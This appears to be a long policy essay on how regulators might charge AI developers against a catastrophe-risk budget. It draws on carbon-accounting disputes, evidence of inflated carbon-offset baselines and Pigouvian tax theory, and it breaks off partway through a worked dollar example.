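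The chances also cannot be summed if the first sufficiently powerful system determines the outcome, as in the race between three developers. Suppose somebody is certain to build such a system, each of the three is equally likely to be first, and whichever system comes first has a 3% chance of escaping control. The total risk is 3% whether there are three developers, two or one, so each has a counterfactual charge of zero, as in the substitute case, although here no attacker is choosing between models.

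Nobody knows whether the first such system would stop the others. Comparable systems currently exist side by side. Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra share the top score on Epoch AI's general index. The independent case is therefore the better starting point for current systems.

### Which running case fits each risk

| Risk | Closest case | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
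| Cyber misuse, once attackers can get an equivalent model | Substitute, but not exact | Moderate |
| Biological misuse, once attackers can get an equivalent model | Substitute, but not exact | Low |
| Accidents | Independent | High when a company weakens safeguards, moderate when it leaves the market |
| Loss of control with systems running side by side | Independent | Moderate |
| Loss of control if the first system settles the outcome | Substitute | Low |

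Confidence is lower for biological misuse because nearly all the detailed comparisons are about hacking, and AISI says those comparisons don't support conclusions about other abilities. For either kind of misuse, the substitute case applies only once an equivalent model is available. Until then, the developer is the only supplier, so it adds the full misuse risk of its model. None of these risks closely matches the joint case, although combinations of models could bring both misuse and loss of control somewhat closer to it.

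A single model can pose all of these risks, so a company can't apply a discount for misuse to the other risks. Suppose a developer's model poses a 3% risk of misuse for which attackers have perfect substitutes, and a separate 1% risk of escaping control. The developer's counterfactual charge is then about 1%, enough to use up the whole budget, even though the model adds nothing to the overall risk of misuse.

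## Whether the charge should divide a total or judge a decision

Two people who agree that three AI models are perfect substitutes can still disagree about what to charge each developer, because they want the number for different purposes. A regulator who keeps a budget needs charges that add up to the total risk, which is 3% in this case. A board deciding whether to release one of the models needs to know how much risk the release would add, which is zero.

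Specialists in life-cycle assessment, which accounts for a product's environmental effects from raw material to waste, have argued over the same choice for decades. Brander, Burritt and Christ (2019), in *Coupling attributional and consequential life cycle assessment*, trace the argument to a 1993 article by Bo Weidema, who wanted assessments to reflect what would happen if someone acted on the results.

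### Two assessments of one fuel

An attributional assessment assigns a product a share of existing emissions, which requires a rule about which emissions count as the product's, such as "everything in its physical supply chain". A consequential assessment estimates how total emissions change if somebody makes the product, so its scope is whatever changes as a result of that decision.

Consequential and attributional methods can give very different answers for biofuels. Ecometrica's *Consequential and Attributional Approaches to LCA* (2008), a guide for policy makers, warned that biofuel reporting tended not to distinguish between the two. At the time, people expected the European Union to tie incentives to how much a biofuel cut emissions compared with fossil fuels.

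Suppose petrol emits 90 grams of carbon dioxide per megajoule, and growing, refining and transporting a wheat-based fuel emits 50 grams (all figures are invented). An attributional comparison gives a saving of 40 grams. But the wheat used to feed people and livestock, and farmers clear forest to grow replacement food. If the clearing releases 60 grams per megajoule of fuel, switching from petrol changes total emissions by 50 + 60 − 90, an increase of 20 grams. The switch increases total emissions whenever clearing releases more than 40 grams per megajoule of fuel.

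In the attributional accounts, the 60 grams belong to the crops that grow on the cleared land, so the accounts of all the world's products can still sum to the world's emissions. But the biofuel's account does not show that the fuel caused the clearing.

Matthew Brander, a carbon-accounting researcher at the University of Edinburgh, describes a real example in *The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of* (2021). Scottish whisky distillers began to burn their grain residues in place of fossil fuels, which lowered the emissions in their own accounts. Livestock farmers who had used the residues as feed then had to buy more soy meal, and growing more soy contributes to deforestation abroad.

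### Why only one kind of figure adds up

Attributional figures sum to the total because the rule assigns each source of emissions once. A national inventory, for example, covers the emissions within a country's borders, so each factory's emissions appear in only one inventory.

Consequential figures don't add up to the actual total, because everybody measures from the same margin. Brander and his co-authors imagine a market that needs 45 units of a product. Four suppliers fill the demand in a fixed order: 10 units at 5 kilograms of emissions each, 10 at 7.5, 15 at 6 and 10 at 10. Actual emissions are 315 kilograms. If a customer buys one unit fewer, the last supplier cuts back, so the decision saves 10 kilograms. This holds even if the customer buys from the cleanest supplier, because somebody else will take the clean unit. Multiplying 10 kilograms by all 45 units gives 450 kilograms, well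 above the actual 315.

The sum can also be too low. If the last supplier emitted only 5 kilograms per unit, the sum would be 225. The substitute case is the extreme, because removing any one developer changes nothing and the sum is therefore zero.

A gross charge is a consequential figure for a world in which the developer's rivals never existed. Gross charging is not the attributional method, although its defenders also talk about responsibility. Gross charges sum to 9% in the substitute case, so they don't divide the actual total any better than counterfactual charges do.

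### The dispute over misleading policy makers

The best-known exchange began when Richard Plevin, Mark Delucchi and Felix Creutzig argued in the *Journal of Industrial Ecology* that attributional figures mislead policy makers who use them to estimate a policy's climate benefits. Such figures don't measure the total change that a decision causes, and nobody can choose rationally without that information.

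Several researchers wrote replies, which Brander and colleagues summarise. Dale and Kim (2014), in *Can the Predictions of Consequential Life Cycle Assessment Be Tested in the Real World?*, doubted that economic models can predict how markets will respond, as did Sangwon Suh and Yi Yang. Brandão, Clift and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Life Cycle Assessment in the Support of Robust (Climate) Policy Making*, defended attributional figures for other purposes, such as product labels and checks on regulatory compliance.

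Plevin and his co-authors accepted that the models are uncertain, but replied that the uncertainty is worth knowing about because a policy maker can then favour options that turn out well under every plausible scenario. In *Response to “On the uncanny capabilities of consequential LCA”* (2014), they accused Suh and Yang of attacking straw men, and pointed out that their own original article had already listed the weaknesses of the consequential method. One was that framing a complex problem in different ways can give different, equally plausible answers. They disagreed less with Brandão and colleagues, because they had already accepted in that article that attributional figures could help to allocate responsibility for harm.

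*Scientific analysis is essential to assess biofuel policy effects* takes the doubt about prediction further. It argues that economic models can estimate how much land-use change a policy might induce under certain assumptions, but can't establish that the policy caused any. An AI company makes the same type of claim when it says attackers would have used a rival's model. Even after an attack, nobody could observe what the attackers would have done without the company's model.

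This is a good reason to distrust precise consequential figures, but it doesn't make attributional figures a good guide to decisions. In the wheat example, suppose a regulator knows only that clearing releases between 20 and 60 grams. The fuel could then reduce emissions by 20 grams or increase them by 20. That answer is unsatisfying, but a regulator who relied on the attributional saving of 40 grams wouldn't know there was any doubt.

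### Brander's two steps

In 2018 Weidema and colleagues went further than Plevin, arguing that a socially responsible decision-maker must always consider consequences and may add attributional figures. They also held that several parties can each take full responsibility for the same impact, because responsibility "is not a conserved quantity like mass". Defenders of gross charging could use the same argument to justify charges that sum to three times the risk.

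Brander and colleagues reply that both methods are necessary. Only attributional figures can show whether everyone's combined activities stay within a limit. They also give a company a defined set of impacts to manage. Consequences alone can't define that set, because a company could make any number of decisions and would be responsible for the results of those it never considered.

The counterfactual charge avoids that difficulty because it is based on the same decision for every developer, whether to be in the market at all. Boards rarely consider that decision. They decide whether to release a particular model, and whether to do it now or in three months, with or without a better filter. So the counterfactual charge isn't quite the right figure for a release decision either. The board needs the same kind of subtraction, applied to the options it is considering.

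Brander and colleagues propose that a company first use an attributional account to define its responsibility and set a target, then use a consequential assessment to check each action it might take to reach the target. Their example is a food company that buys fish from trawlers that damage the seabed and aims to halve the damage within two years. Switching to farmed fish would remove all of this damage from its account. But the consequential assessment shows that other food companies would buy the wild fish instead, and the damage would continue. So the food company works with the trawler company to fit less harmful fishing gear.

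They insist on keeping the two calculations separate. Brander's 2021 paper describes British government guidance that used to give recycled waste a negative emissions figure, because recycling avoids emissions from landfill. The resulting company totals no longer summed to actual emissions, and they didn't show the full effect of recycling either. Similarly, if the three developers in the substitute case each started with a 1% share, and one deducted its whole share because attackers would otherwise have used a rival's model, the charges would sum to 2% and a third of the risk would be missing from the budget.

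### The revision of the electricity rules

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which publishes some of the most widely used standards for companies' emissions accounts, is considering this question for electricity. Its current rules require companies to report the emissions from the electricity they buy in two ways, both of them attributional. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based figure uses the emissions of the power sources the company has contracts with.

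The organisation opened two public consultations in October 2025, one on these inventory rules and one on consequential methods. It proposed that large companies match their clean-power contracts to their consumption hour by hour, and that the power come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it. Under the hourly rule, these companies would no longer be able to cover their night-time consumption with a contract for solar power.

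The first consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses, and GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports low support for both requirements, especially among companies and industry groups. Respondents disagreed about what the figure was for. Some wanted a more accurate record of the electricity a company uses. Others wanted the rules to lead to new clean power stations, and a few of their proposals would let companies claim clean power only from newer projects. Such a rule would put a consequential test inside an attributional account, a kind of mixing Brander warns against.

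Brander (2025) raises a more basic objection to the market-based figure in *Six things wrong with the GHG Protocol's proposals*, arguing that it reflects the purchase of attributes associated with generation and not of the electricity itself. Brander and colleagues asked in February 2025 what justifies one customer in reporting the emissions of one power station when several feed the same grid. They think only a causal relationship would justify this.

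GHG Protocol's consultation on consequential methods received 185 responses. The trade group ACORE, in its *GHG Protocol Electricity-Sector Consequential Methods Public Consultation Response* (2026), supported developing such a method. But GHG Protocol's *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) reports that 84 of the 133 respondents who gave a view on the proposed formula, or 63%, thought it inappropriate. The formula multiplies an amount of electricity by the marginal emission rate, the rate for the power stations that respond to a change in supply or demand. Critics said it required too much hourly data. They also called it one-sided because it counted emissions a clean project avoids but not those a company's own consumption causes. Respondents also worried that a utility, a buyer and a battery owner could all claim credit for avoiding the same emissions.

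Some respondents raised the reverse of the moving baseline problem. If a clean project helps improve the grid and the assessor recalculates the baseline every year, the project's benefit appears to shrink as the grid gets cleaner. Several suggested fixing the baseline at the start and still reporting results annually.

On 29 July 2026, the organisation published the results and announced a joint corporate standard with the International Organization for Standardization. Its board wants further work on several market-based approaches, to suit people with different ideas of what the figure should achieve. Companies can already report their physical emissions, their market-based emissions and the effects of their actions separately, "without netting between categories". The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute had proposed a similar separation, with four statements, in *What is GHG Accounting*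 (2025).

The organisation published a summary of almost 500 responses on this structure in September. It expects to release a draft of the whole standard for consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and plans to publish the final version at the end of 2028. As of December 2026, the 2015 electricity rules still apply and the dispute is unresolved.

The move towards separate statements shows only what one standard-setter and many of its respondents prefer, but their field has far better data than AI does. Anthropic also publishes two figures, its absolute and marginal risk, but neither is a share of the actual total, so a regulator couldn't add either to other companies' figures.

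### Charging by share of dangerous use

A closer equivalent of an attributional account would charge developers according to whose models attackers actually use:

use charge of i = v(N) × (dangerous use of i's model ÷ dangerous use of all models)

Each use counts in proportion to its chance of leading to a catastrophe, so a thousand idle questions about pathogens may count for less than one competent group's project. In the substitute case, if attackers are split evenly among the three models, each developer's charge is 1%. If they prefer one model, its developer is charged more. The table also shows what happens if that developer, A, then makes its model harmless.

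| Substitute case | A | B | C | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers spread evenly | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| 80% of dangerous use is on A's model, 15% on B's, 5% on C's | 2.4% | 0.45% | 0.15% | 3% |
| A makes its model harmless and attackers switch | 0% | 2.25% | 0.75% | 3% |

Shapley shares would be 1% each in the first two rows, because they don't depend on which of several equally dangerous models attackers choose. With the use charge, the regulator also doesn't have to estimate the risk for groups of companies that never existed. It needs only the total risk and a record or forecast of who uses which model.

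The rule also works in the other cases if the regulator splits each attack equally among the models that contributed to it. In the joint case, every attack uses all three models, so each developer is charged 1%. If any two of the three models are enough, and attackers choose evenly among the pairs, each developer is again charged 1%, whereas its gross and counterfactual charges are both zero. For loss of control, which involves no attacker, the regulator could charge the developer whose system escapes, which gives 0.99% each in the independent case. The equal split is only a convention, but attributional methods always need some convention of this kind.

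Measuring dangerous use would be much harder than applying the formula. Catastrophes are too rare to count, so a regulator would probably rely on attempts that developers detect. A company that monitors its users closely would detect more attempts than a careless one, and so be charged more. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with copies on their own computers. Brander notes that an attributional emissions figure is, at least in principle, physically measurable, while a consequential one is not. The use charge lacks that advantage because both the total and the shares are estimates.

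The rule also charges nothing for a dangerous model that attackers happen not to use, even though removing the popular model might not reduce the risk because attackers could switch to the unused one.

### Whether one number can serve both purposes

When developers' risks hardly overlap, a regulator could enter one figure in the budget and use the same figure to judge a decision. In the independent case, the use charge is 0.99% and the counterfactual charge is 0.98%, and nobody can estimate either precisely enough to tell them apart.

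An enforced budget might extend this to risks that do overlap. Emissions trading schemes rely on facility accounts, which Brander classes as attributional. Each plant needs permits for its own emissions, and an owner considering a new filter can compare its cost with the price of permits without modelling the rest of the economy. If production moves to another plant in the scheme, that plant needs more permits, so the shift is still counted and the limit holds. By this reasoning, the whisky distillers' accounts were misleading only because nobody had capped the emissions from growing soy.

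In the same way, when A makes its model harmless, the use charges of B and C rise to 2.25% and 0.75%. A has received credit before anybody is safer. But the budget is still overspent, so the regulator turns to B and C, and the risk disappears once they make their models harmless too. A's safeguards were necessary for that result, and it seems fair to credit them. Each developer could make the right decision by looking only at its own charge.

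The case against a single number is a short proof. Suppose that a rule meets three conditions:

- The charges always sum to the total risk.
- A developer whose model is harmless pays nothing.
- A developer's charge falls only if the total risk falls.

In the substitute case, the charges sum to 3%, so at least one developer's charge is above zero. If that developer makes its model harmless, its charge must fall to zero. But the total stays at 3% because attackers switch to the other models, which breaks the third condition. Therefore, no rule can meet all three conditions.

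The first and third conditions come from an indicator of environmental responsibility that João Rodrigues and colleagues designed in 2006. Weidema and colleagues objected that no single method could satisfy both conditions, and Brander and colleagues agree, so they use two methods. Using only one number wouldn't resolve the disagreement either. Rodrigues and Domingos (2008) compared the 2006 indicator with a rival and concluded that the two have different implications for environmental policy.

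The argument from emissions trading doesn't refute the proof, because it drops the third condition and depends on the regulator to deal with the consequences. The regulator would need an enforced limit covering every developer that attackers could turn to, and no such limit exists. If an equally dangerous open model is available from a country outside the scheme, A, B and C could all reduce their use charges to zero while the public still faces a 3% risk.

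For misuse, a regulator therefore needs both a developer's share of the total risk, to charge against the budget, and a separate estimate of how much each decision would change that total. For accidents and loss of control, one figure is usually enough, as long as the systems fail independently.

The gross and counterfactual figures for misuse will often conflict. A developer in the substitute case has a 1% share of the risk, but withdrawing its model would remove none of it. The food company faced the same conflict, and it kept its supplier and worked to make the trawling less harmful. The developer could likewise accept the 1% charge and help the other two developers install its safeguards. If all three models become safe, each developer's share and the total risk will both fall.

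## Whether a claimed baseline can be checked: evidence from carbon offsets

Any estimate of what a decision changes depends on a baseline that nobody can observe. The carbon offset market is the largest trial of paying people based on such a baseline. Someone who runs a project meant to cut emissions, such as a wind farm or a forest protection scheme, earns one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide the project keeps out of the air. A polluter can then buy the credit and emit a tonne more than its limit allows. If the project never avoided that tonne, total emissions rise.

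### How a project earns its credits

The calculation is a subtraction:

emission reduction = baseline emissions − (project emissions + leakage)

Leakage means emissions that a project pushes elsewhere, for example when loggers move from a protected forest to a neighbouring one. Suppose a factory has a baseline of 1,000 tonnes a year, emits 600 after a refit and causes no leakage, so it earns 400 credits. An inspector can measure the 600 tonnes but not the 1,000. If the factory would have emitted only 700 tonnes without the refit, the real reduction is 100 tonnes and the other 300 credits correspond to no reduction.

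A higher baseline gives the factory more credits, just as it gives an AI developer a smaller counterfactual charge.

A project must also show additionality, meaning that it would not have gone ahead without the money from credits. Crediting schemes commonly use three tests. An investment test compares the project's expected rate of return with a benchmark, and the project passes if it reaches the benchmark only with income from credits. A barrier test checks whether some other obstacle, such as a shortage of trained staff, would have stopped the project. A common-practice test checks whether people in the area already build similar projects without credits.

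A small adjustment to a forecast can change the result of the investment test. If the benchmark is 12% and a wind farm would earn 12.5% without credits, its developer can bring the figure down to 11.5% by forecasting slightly less wind. Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, note that developers' applications often relied on subjective arguments or left out the underlying data, and that the authorities could not verify the results even when the applications were detailed.

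Nobody in the transaction loses money if the baseline is too high. The seller has more credits to sell, and the buyer can meet its target more cheaply with credits that count in full whether or not the reductions were real. The project's developer usually hires and pays the auditor, who may lose future work by being strict.

### Wind farms that needed no help

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), created under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, let industrialised countries meet part of their targets by paying for emission cuts in developing ones. Each project had to satisfy the host country's government, an accredited auditor and the CDM's executive board. Calel and colleagues examined how well these checks worked for Indian wind power, where experts had expected the CDM to do particularly well. They collected data on 1,346 wind farms from 1992 to 2013, 476 of which had registered for credits.

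They looked for farms with credits that were plainly better investments than a farm somebody had built without credits in the same state and year, rather than estimating what each farm would have earned. The farm with credits had to be at least as large, as windy and as close to a grid connection. For example, a 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi in Gujarat received CDM support in 2011. Ten miles away, another developer finished a 7.5-megawatt farm in the same year without support, although the site had less wind and was three miles farther from a substation. If the small farm was worth building without credits, the large one almost certainly was too.

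Calel and colleagues found 257 such farms, which accounted for 52% of the credits that the CDM approved for Indian wind power. This is a minimum, because the method cannot detect an unnecessary subsidy where nobody built a worse farm for comparison. They calculate that a lottery would have given these farms fewer credits than the CDM did. They say this is partly because the Indian authorities favoured large, well-placed projects, which served the country's development goals but needed the least help. The executive board had limited resources and limited political freedom to reject these projects.

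The farms without credits might have had some hidden advantage, so Calel and colleagues compared farms within the same village, with turbines from the same manufacturer and with the same type of developer, and the result held. The credits may also have helped the whole Indian wind industry to grow. But for that growth to make up for the wasted credits, each credit that went to the remaining farms would have had to save 2.12 tonnes instead of one. Those farms would need to have caused half of the wind capacity that India built outside the CDM.

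The method needs projects that received no credits. Calel and colleagues considered studying China too, but couldn't identify any wind farms there without CDM support. Chan and Huenteler did compare 2,051 Chinese wind farms, 1,494 of which had CDM finance, and found no significant evidence that the farms with credits were less viable without them.

### Forests compared with other forests

For a forest project, the baseline is a forecast of how much forest people would have cleared without the project. Project developers have usually based the forecast on past deforestation in a reference area they chose at the start. Years later, researchers can check the forecast against deforestation on similar unprotected land.

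*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (West and colleagues, 2023) compared deforestation at 26 project sites in six countries with deforestation in a synthetic control for each site. Each control was a weighted mixture of unprotected areas chosen to resemble the site before the project began. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. A 2020 study by West and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about projects in the Brazilian Amazon. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined the two studies and calculated that only 8.2% of the credits from the 32 projects with enough data represented real reductions.

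Verra, the largest certifier of carbon credits, questioned the method of the 2023 study. According to Third World Network, it also disputed newspaper reports, based on an earlier version of the study, that many of the credits were "worthless", though it accepted that there was room for improvement. West and colleagues blamed the way projects set their baselines. They did not argue against paying for forest protection, and wanted urgent revisions that would preserve the incentive to conserve forests.

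The choice of control areas is the weak point of any such study, because a researcher who picks forests less threatened than the project's will underestimate what the project achieved. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues provide a partial check. They matched small patches of forest and found that 42% of credits were real, about five times the figure from the two studies by West and colleagues. Much of the gap arises because the two teams studied different projects. For the 26 projects that both covered, the estimates were 10.5% and 18.5%.

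The two teams' estimates agree less for individual projects. Their correlation was only 0.4, so a project that did well in one analysis could do badly in the other. There is strong evidence that these projects as a group received far too many credits, but a regulator would have much weaker evidence for correcting the credits of any one project.

A wrong forecast doesn't prove that anybody cheated, because deforestation can fall across a whole region for reasons no project developer could have foreseen. But honest mistakes should include underestimates as well as overestimates, and the great majority of these projects overestimated their benefits.

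### Factories that made more gas to destroy

HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make certain refrigerants. Under the CDM and a related scheme, factories could earn credits by destroying it. Additionality was fairly easy to show for these projects, because a factory has no reason to destroy the gas without payment or regulation.

The payment, however, gave factories a reason to produce more waste gas. Calel and colleagues describe earlier research showing that Chinese and Russian factories ran overtime to make it, since the credits were worth far more than the refrigerant. One of those studies, by Lambert Schneider, looked at 19 CDM projects and found that the two with periods when they could not claim credits generated less waste gas in those periods. In Russia, waste gas rose abruptly once plants could earn more credits by producing more.

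Probst and colleagues used the plants' output without this incentive as the baseline and estimated that 68% of the HFC-23 credits were real. By that estimate, a plant that would have produced 68 tonnes of the gas without the incentive produced about 100. For SF6, another industrial greenhouse gas, only 16% of the credits were real, and waste gas at the Russian plants was up to 85 times the standard values.

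The wind and forest developers only misjudged or misdescribed what would have happened, while these factories changed the quantity used to set the baseline. The CDM's board eventually revised the method, but most plants never used the new version because demand had collapsed and they had stopped issuing credits.

### How many credits were real

Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which together covered about a fifth of all the credits ever issued. They calculated what share of each type's credits represented real reductions:

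| Project type | Real share of credits | What researchers compared with |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% | The same plants without the incentive to produce more |
| Forest protection | 25% | Similar unprotected forest |
| SF6 destruction | 16% | The same plants without the incentive, and standard values |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Published research and one randomised trial |
| Wind power in China | None detected | Wind farms without credits |
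| Forest management in the United States | None detected | Similar land without credits |

Altogether, about 812 million of 972 million credits probably did not represent real reductions, which leaves about 16% that did.

That figure has errors in both directions. Probst and colleagues counted a project type as achieving nothing if the studies found no statistically significant effect, although they could have missed a small one. For example, the one randomised trial, which covered 187 Indian households, found no significant difference in wood use between those that received a new stove and those that didn't, perhaps partly because 40% of the recipients also kept using the old one. But most of the studies left out some causes of excess credits, such as leakage or forests that later burned down. Members of the team, including West and Schneider, had also written several of the studies, so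 the synthesis is not a fully independent check on their work.

### Repairs

One remedy is to stop sellers from setting their own baselines. California's forest programme often uses the average amount of carbon per hectare for a type of forest across a region. Landowners can't inflate that average, but they can choose whether to join. If the average is 100 tonnes per hectare, an owner whose forest already holds 120 can earn credits for the extra 20 without changing anything, while an owner with 80 has little reason to apply. In a study of 90 projects, the enrolled land had indeed seen less logging than average for decades before the owners joined, and the researchers found no overall sign that the credits changed how owners managed it.

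Verra moved in the same direction in November 2023, when it published a method under which Verra itself manages how forest baselines are set. This stops developers from choosing a convenient reference area. But a certifier that charges for each credit it issues also benefits from issuing more.

Some programmes no longer accept project types that fail too often. The certifiers Verra and Gold Standard now exclude wind farms in most countries, although the newer Global Carbon Council still accepts them. Better measurement also helps. Of the cookstove methods Probst and colleagues discuss, the one with the lowest risk of excess credits meters stoves or fuel directly instead of asking households how often they cook.

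The most ambitious reform is the crediting mechanism under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement, which replaces the CDM. The CDM closes at the end of 2026, according to Argus Media's *UN issues first credits under Article 6.4's Pacm* (2026). The UN's climate body, the UNFCCC, set out the new mechanism's baseline rules in *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, a standard that took effect on 16 May 2025. A baseline can come from the best available technology, from a benchmark based on at most the best-performing fifth of comparable activities, or from existing or past emissions. The standard encourages the first two because they leave project developers less room to select favourable data.

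A baseline set from past emissions must be cut in the first year by at least a tenth of the gap between it and the project's expected emissions, or by more if the baseline is very uncertain. For the factory with a baseline of 1,000 tonnes and expected emissions of 600, the gap is 400, so the minimum cut is 40 tonnes and the factory earns 360 credits. After the first year, every type of baseline must fall by at least 1% a year, with limited exceptions for technology and benchmark baselines. The project must also make a cautious estimate of its business-as-usual emissions, update it every year, and use that as the baseline whenever it is lower.

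Martin Hession, who chaired the mechanism's Supervisory Body, described the starting point as "10 percent lower for historic emissions", according to Manila Bulletin's *Justification sought on UN body's emissions baseline adjustment* (2025). The minimum cut is actually less than a tenth of the whole baseline, which would be 100 tonnes for the factory. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch objected to the draft rules in *CMW inputs to SBM on the Baseline standard* (2025), partly because the proposed cut seemed too small for its purpose.

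A cut of this size also does little to correct a badly inflated baseline. If the factory would have emitted 700 tonnes anyway, it should earn 100 credits, but it would still earn 360. The cautious estimate of business as usual is supposed to catch such errors, but the standard allows projects to use their own internal data for it.

### The first credits under the new mechanism

The Supervisory Body approved the first credits in February 2026, for a programme that distributes cookstoves in Myanmar. UNFCCC's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026) reports that updated values and more conservative calculations resulted in about 40% fewer credits than under the CDM. The body's chair said this ensured that each credited tonne "genuinely represents a tonne reduced".

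Carbon Market Watch's *Out of the frying pan, into the cookstove* (2026) disputes that. It estimates that the programme originally stood to receive 1.1 million credits and that the reduction left just under 650,000, still about seven times the roughly 90,000 that were justified. It argues that the main remaining error is that the calculation ignores households that keep using their old stoves. Carbon Market Watch campaigns on the issue, but its estimate that about one credit in seven is real is close to the 11% that Probst and colleagues found for cookstoves generally. However, the two figures are not independent because they draw on much of the same research.

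The war in Myanmar made checking especially difficult in this case. Campaigners complained in Global Forest Coalition's *Open Letter to the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* (6 October 2026) that the auditors had made no site visits and had relied on 22 online interviews to check a programme that had distributed nearly a million stoves. They asked the Supervisory Body to suspend the credits.

As of late 2026, the new baseline rules have almost no track record. The first credits don't show whether the rules work, because the programme that produced them moved over from the CDM and used an old CDM method. More than 165 other projects are making the same move. According to Carbon Market Watch's *First wave of Article 6 carbon credits misfire spectacularly* (2025), negotiators considered a request to reassess whether such projects were additional, but left it out of the final text. The Supervisory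 Body has since adopted its first new method, for landfill gas (Carbon Mechanisms, *Key Outcomes of 19th Meeting of the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body*). But in July 2026, Jain's *Host country approvals narrow PACM pipeline* still described the rollout of methods as a constraint on supply.

Outside scrutiny has made some difference, though. In 2025, Carbon Market Watch calculated that another cookstove programme was due to receive 26 times too many credits. The Supervisory Body then required projects moving over from the CDM to use the updated values, which it had previously only encouraged.

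### How much carries over to AI

Offset developers overstated their baselines even though they had to publish a method and pass an outside audit. AI companies have the same incentive, because a company benefits from saying that its rivals already pose the same danger, and under most current policies it judges that claim itself. The 16% figure cannot be used to estimate how far AI companies might exaggerate, because it depends on the particular mixture of stove, forest and factory projects.

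A fairly small exaggeration of the baseline would be enough to hide a large charge. Suppose a developer in the substitute case reports a charge of zero, but its rivals would pose only a 2% risk without it. The developer has then added one percentage point of risk, which is the entire annual budget.

The mistake would also be harder to discover. Researchers can use satellites to measure how much forest people have cleared, so they can at least compare a forecast with what happened later on similar land. A catastrophe budget deals with events that should almost never happen. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 74% if the true risk is 3% a year, and 90% if it is 1%, so a regulator would learn very little from ten quiet years about which figure was right. An AI developer's charge is also the difference between two estimates, whereas in a carbon calculation only the baseline is hypothetical.

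AI also lacks a comparison group. Calel and colleagues could use 870 Indian wind farms without credits for comparison. There are about a dozen leading AI developers, and they all watch and respond to one another. Forest researchers could draw a fairly reliable conclusion about dozens of projects together even though they disagreed about individual ones. An AI regulator would need reliable figures for individual companies and would have no large group over which the errors might average out.

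An AI baseline also depends on rivals' decisions, which the baseline itself may influence, whereas the owner of an unprotected forest does not cut down more trees because a nearby project predicted it. An observer who later checked such a circular baseline might therefore find it accurate. The HFC-23 factories are the closest parallel, because they too changed the conditions from which their baseline was calculated. A developer could do something similar by publishing methods that made rival models more dangerous and then counting that danger in its baseline.

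With so few developers, an AI regulator with enough staff could test every leading model itself, while the CDM's board had to deal with thousands of projects. A company accused of selling a dangerous model would also have a reason to dispute the accusation, whereas no one had a similar reason to dispute the hypothetical emissions in a carbon baseline. And if the budget applied to every developer, companies could not exploit an average baseline by choosing whether to join, as California's landowners did.

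A regulator could also borrow the method that Calel and colleagues used for wind farms. Suppose a company says that attackers would have done just as well with a rival's model. The regulator can reject this claim without estimating what attackers would have done if the rival's model is more expensive, more likely to refuse, weaker at some of the necessary tasks and no better at the rest. Like the wind-farm test, this would catch only the clearest cases. It would not settle the comparison between GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, because each was better at a different part of an attack.

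An automatic cut to the baseline, as under Article 6.4, would do less for AI. The UN's minimum first-year cut is a tenth of the gap between the baseline and the actual level. In the substitute case there is no gap, so the cut would be zero. Even if the regulator cut the whole baseline by a tenth, from 3% to 2.7%, each developer's charge would be only 0.3%. The three charges would sum to 0.9%, just inside the budget, while the actual risk would still be 3%. To make the charges sum to 3%, the regulator would have to cut the baseline by a third, and to work out that figure it would first have to estimate the total risk and how far the models could replace one another.

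## What each charge gives developers a reason to do

A regulator could turn any of these charges into a yearly fee by multiplying it by the cost of a catastrophe. Each developer would then compare its fee with the cost of making its model safe, so the choice of charge would affect the total risk as well as who pays for it. The standard economic advice on such fees goes back to Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920).

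### A tax equal to marginal damage

A Pigouvian tax charges a polluter for the harm that one more unit of its pollution does. Suppose each extra tonne of smoke does $50 of harm. A factory could cut one tonne for $20, a second for $40 and a third for $80. With a tax of $50 a tonne, it makes the first two cuts and pays the tax on the third tonne. This is the best result for society, because the third cut would cost more than the harm it prevents. The regulator needs to know the harm but not the factory's costs.

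The tax still works if the damage from each additional tonne rises smoothly with the amount of pollution. As factories cut back, each further cut prevents less damage and costs more, so the damage prevented equals the cost at only one level of pollution. A regulator can bring the factories to that level by keeping the tax equal to the marginal damage.

### When the first polluter does nearly all the harm

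Now suppose that ten factories drain into a lake, and the waste from any one of them is enough to kill nearly all the fish. A healthy fishery would be worth $100 million a year. While the other nine factories keep polluting, the tenth adds almost no damage, so its tax is close to zero and it has no reason to spend $2 million a year on a filter. Yet filters on all ten factories would cost $20 million a year and restore the fishery.

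In this example, each cut prevents more harm than the one before. The lake has two local optima, no filters and ten filters, and a small change from either makes things worse. Economists call this non-convexity. Pigou knew that an economy could have several "relative maxima", like hills of different heights, but he was thinking of industries that become more efficient as they grow and of tastes that people acquire.

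Two 1972 papers showed that pollution alone can cause the problem. William Baumol and David Bradford found that a strong enough harmful side effect creates several local optima, even if the industries involved would otherwise have only one. A tax equal to marginal damage can then keep the economy at the wrong optimum. Starrett (1972), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities*, started from the fact that a victim can always shut down, after which more pollution does it no further harm. If victims could sell permits to pollute, a closed fishery would offer unlimited permits at any price above zero, so the market would have no equilibrium.

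Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental Nonconvexities in Arrovian Markets and a Coasian Solution*, agree that such markets fail but blame the way Starrett sets them up. Even in a better market, one factory's waste would still be enough to kill the fish in the lake. Interchangeable AI models create the same difficulty, because an attacker needs only one of them.

### The substitute case in dollars

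Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. In the substitute case, a 3% yearly chance of that is an expected loss of $30 billion. Safeguards cost each developer $5 billion a year and make its model harmless, so the three developers could prevent the $30 billion loss for $15 billion. (Both the loss and the cost of safeguards are invented.)

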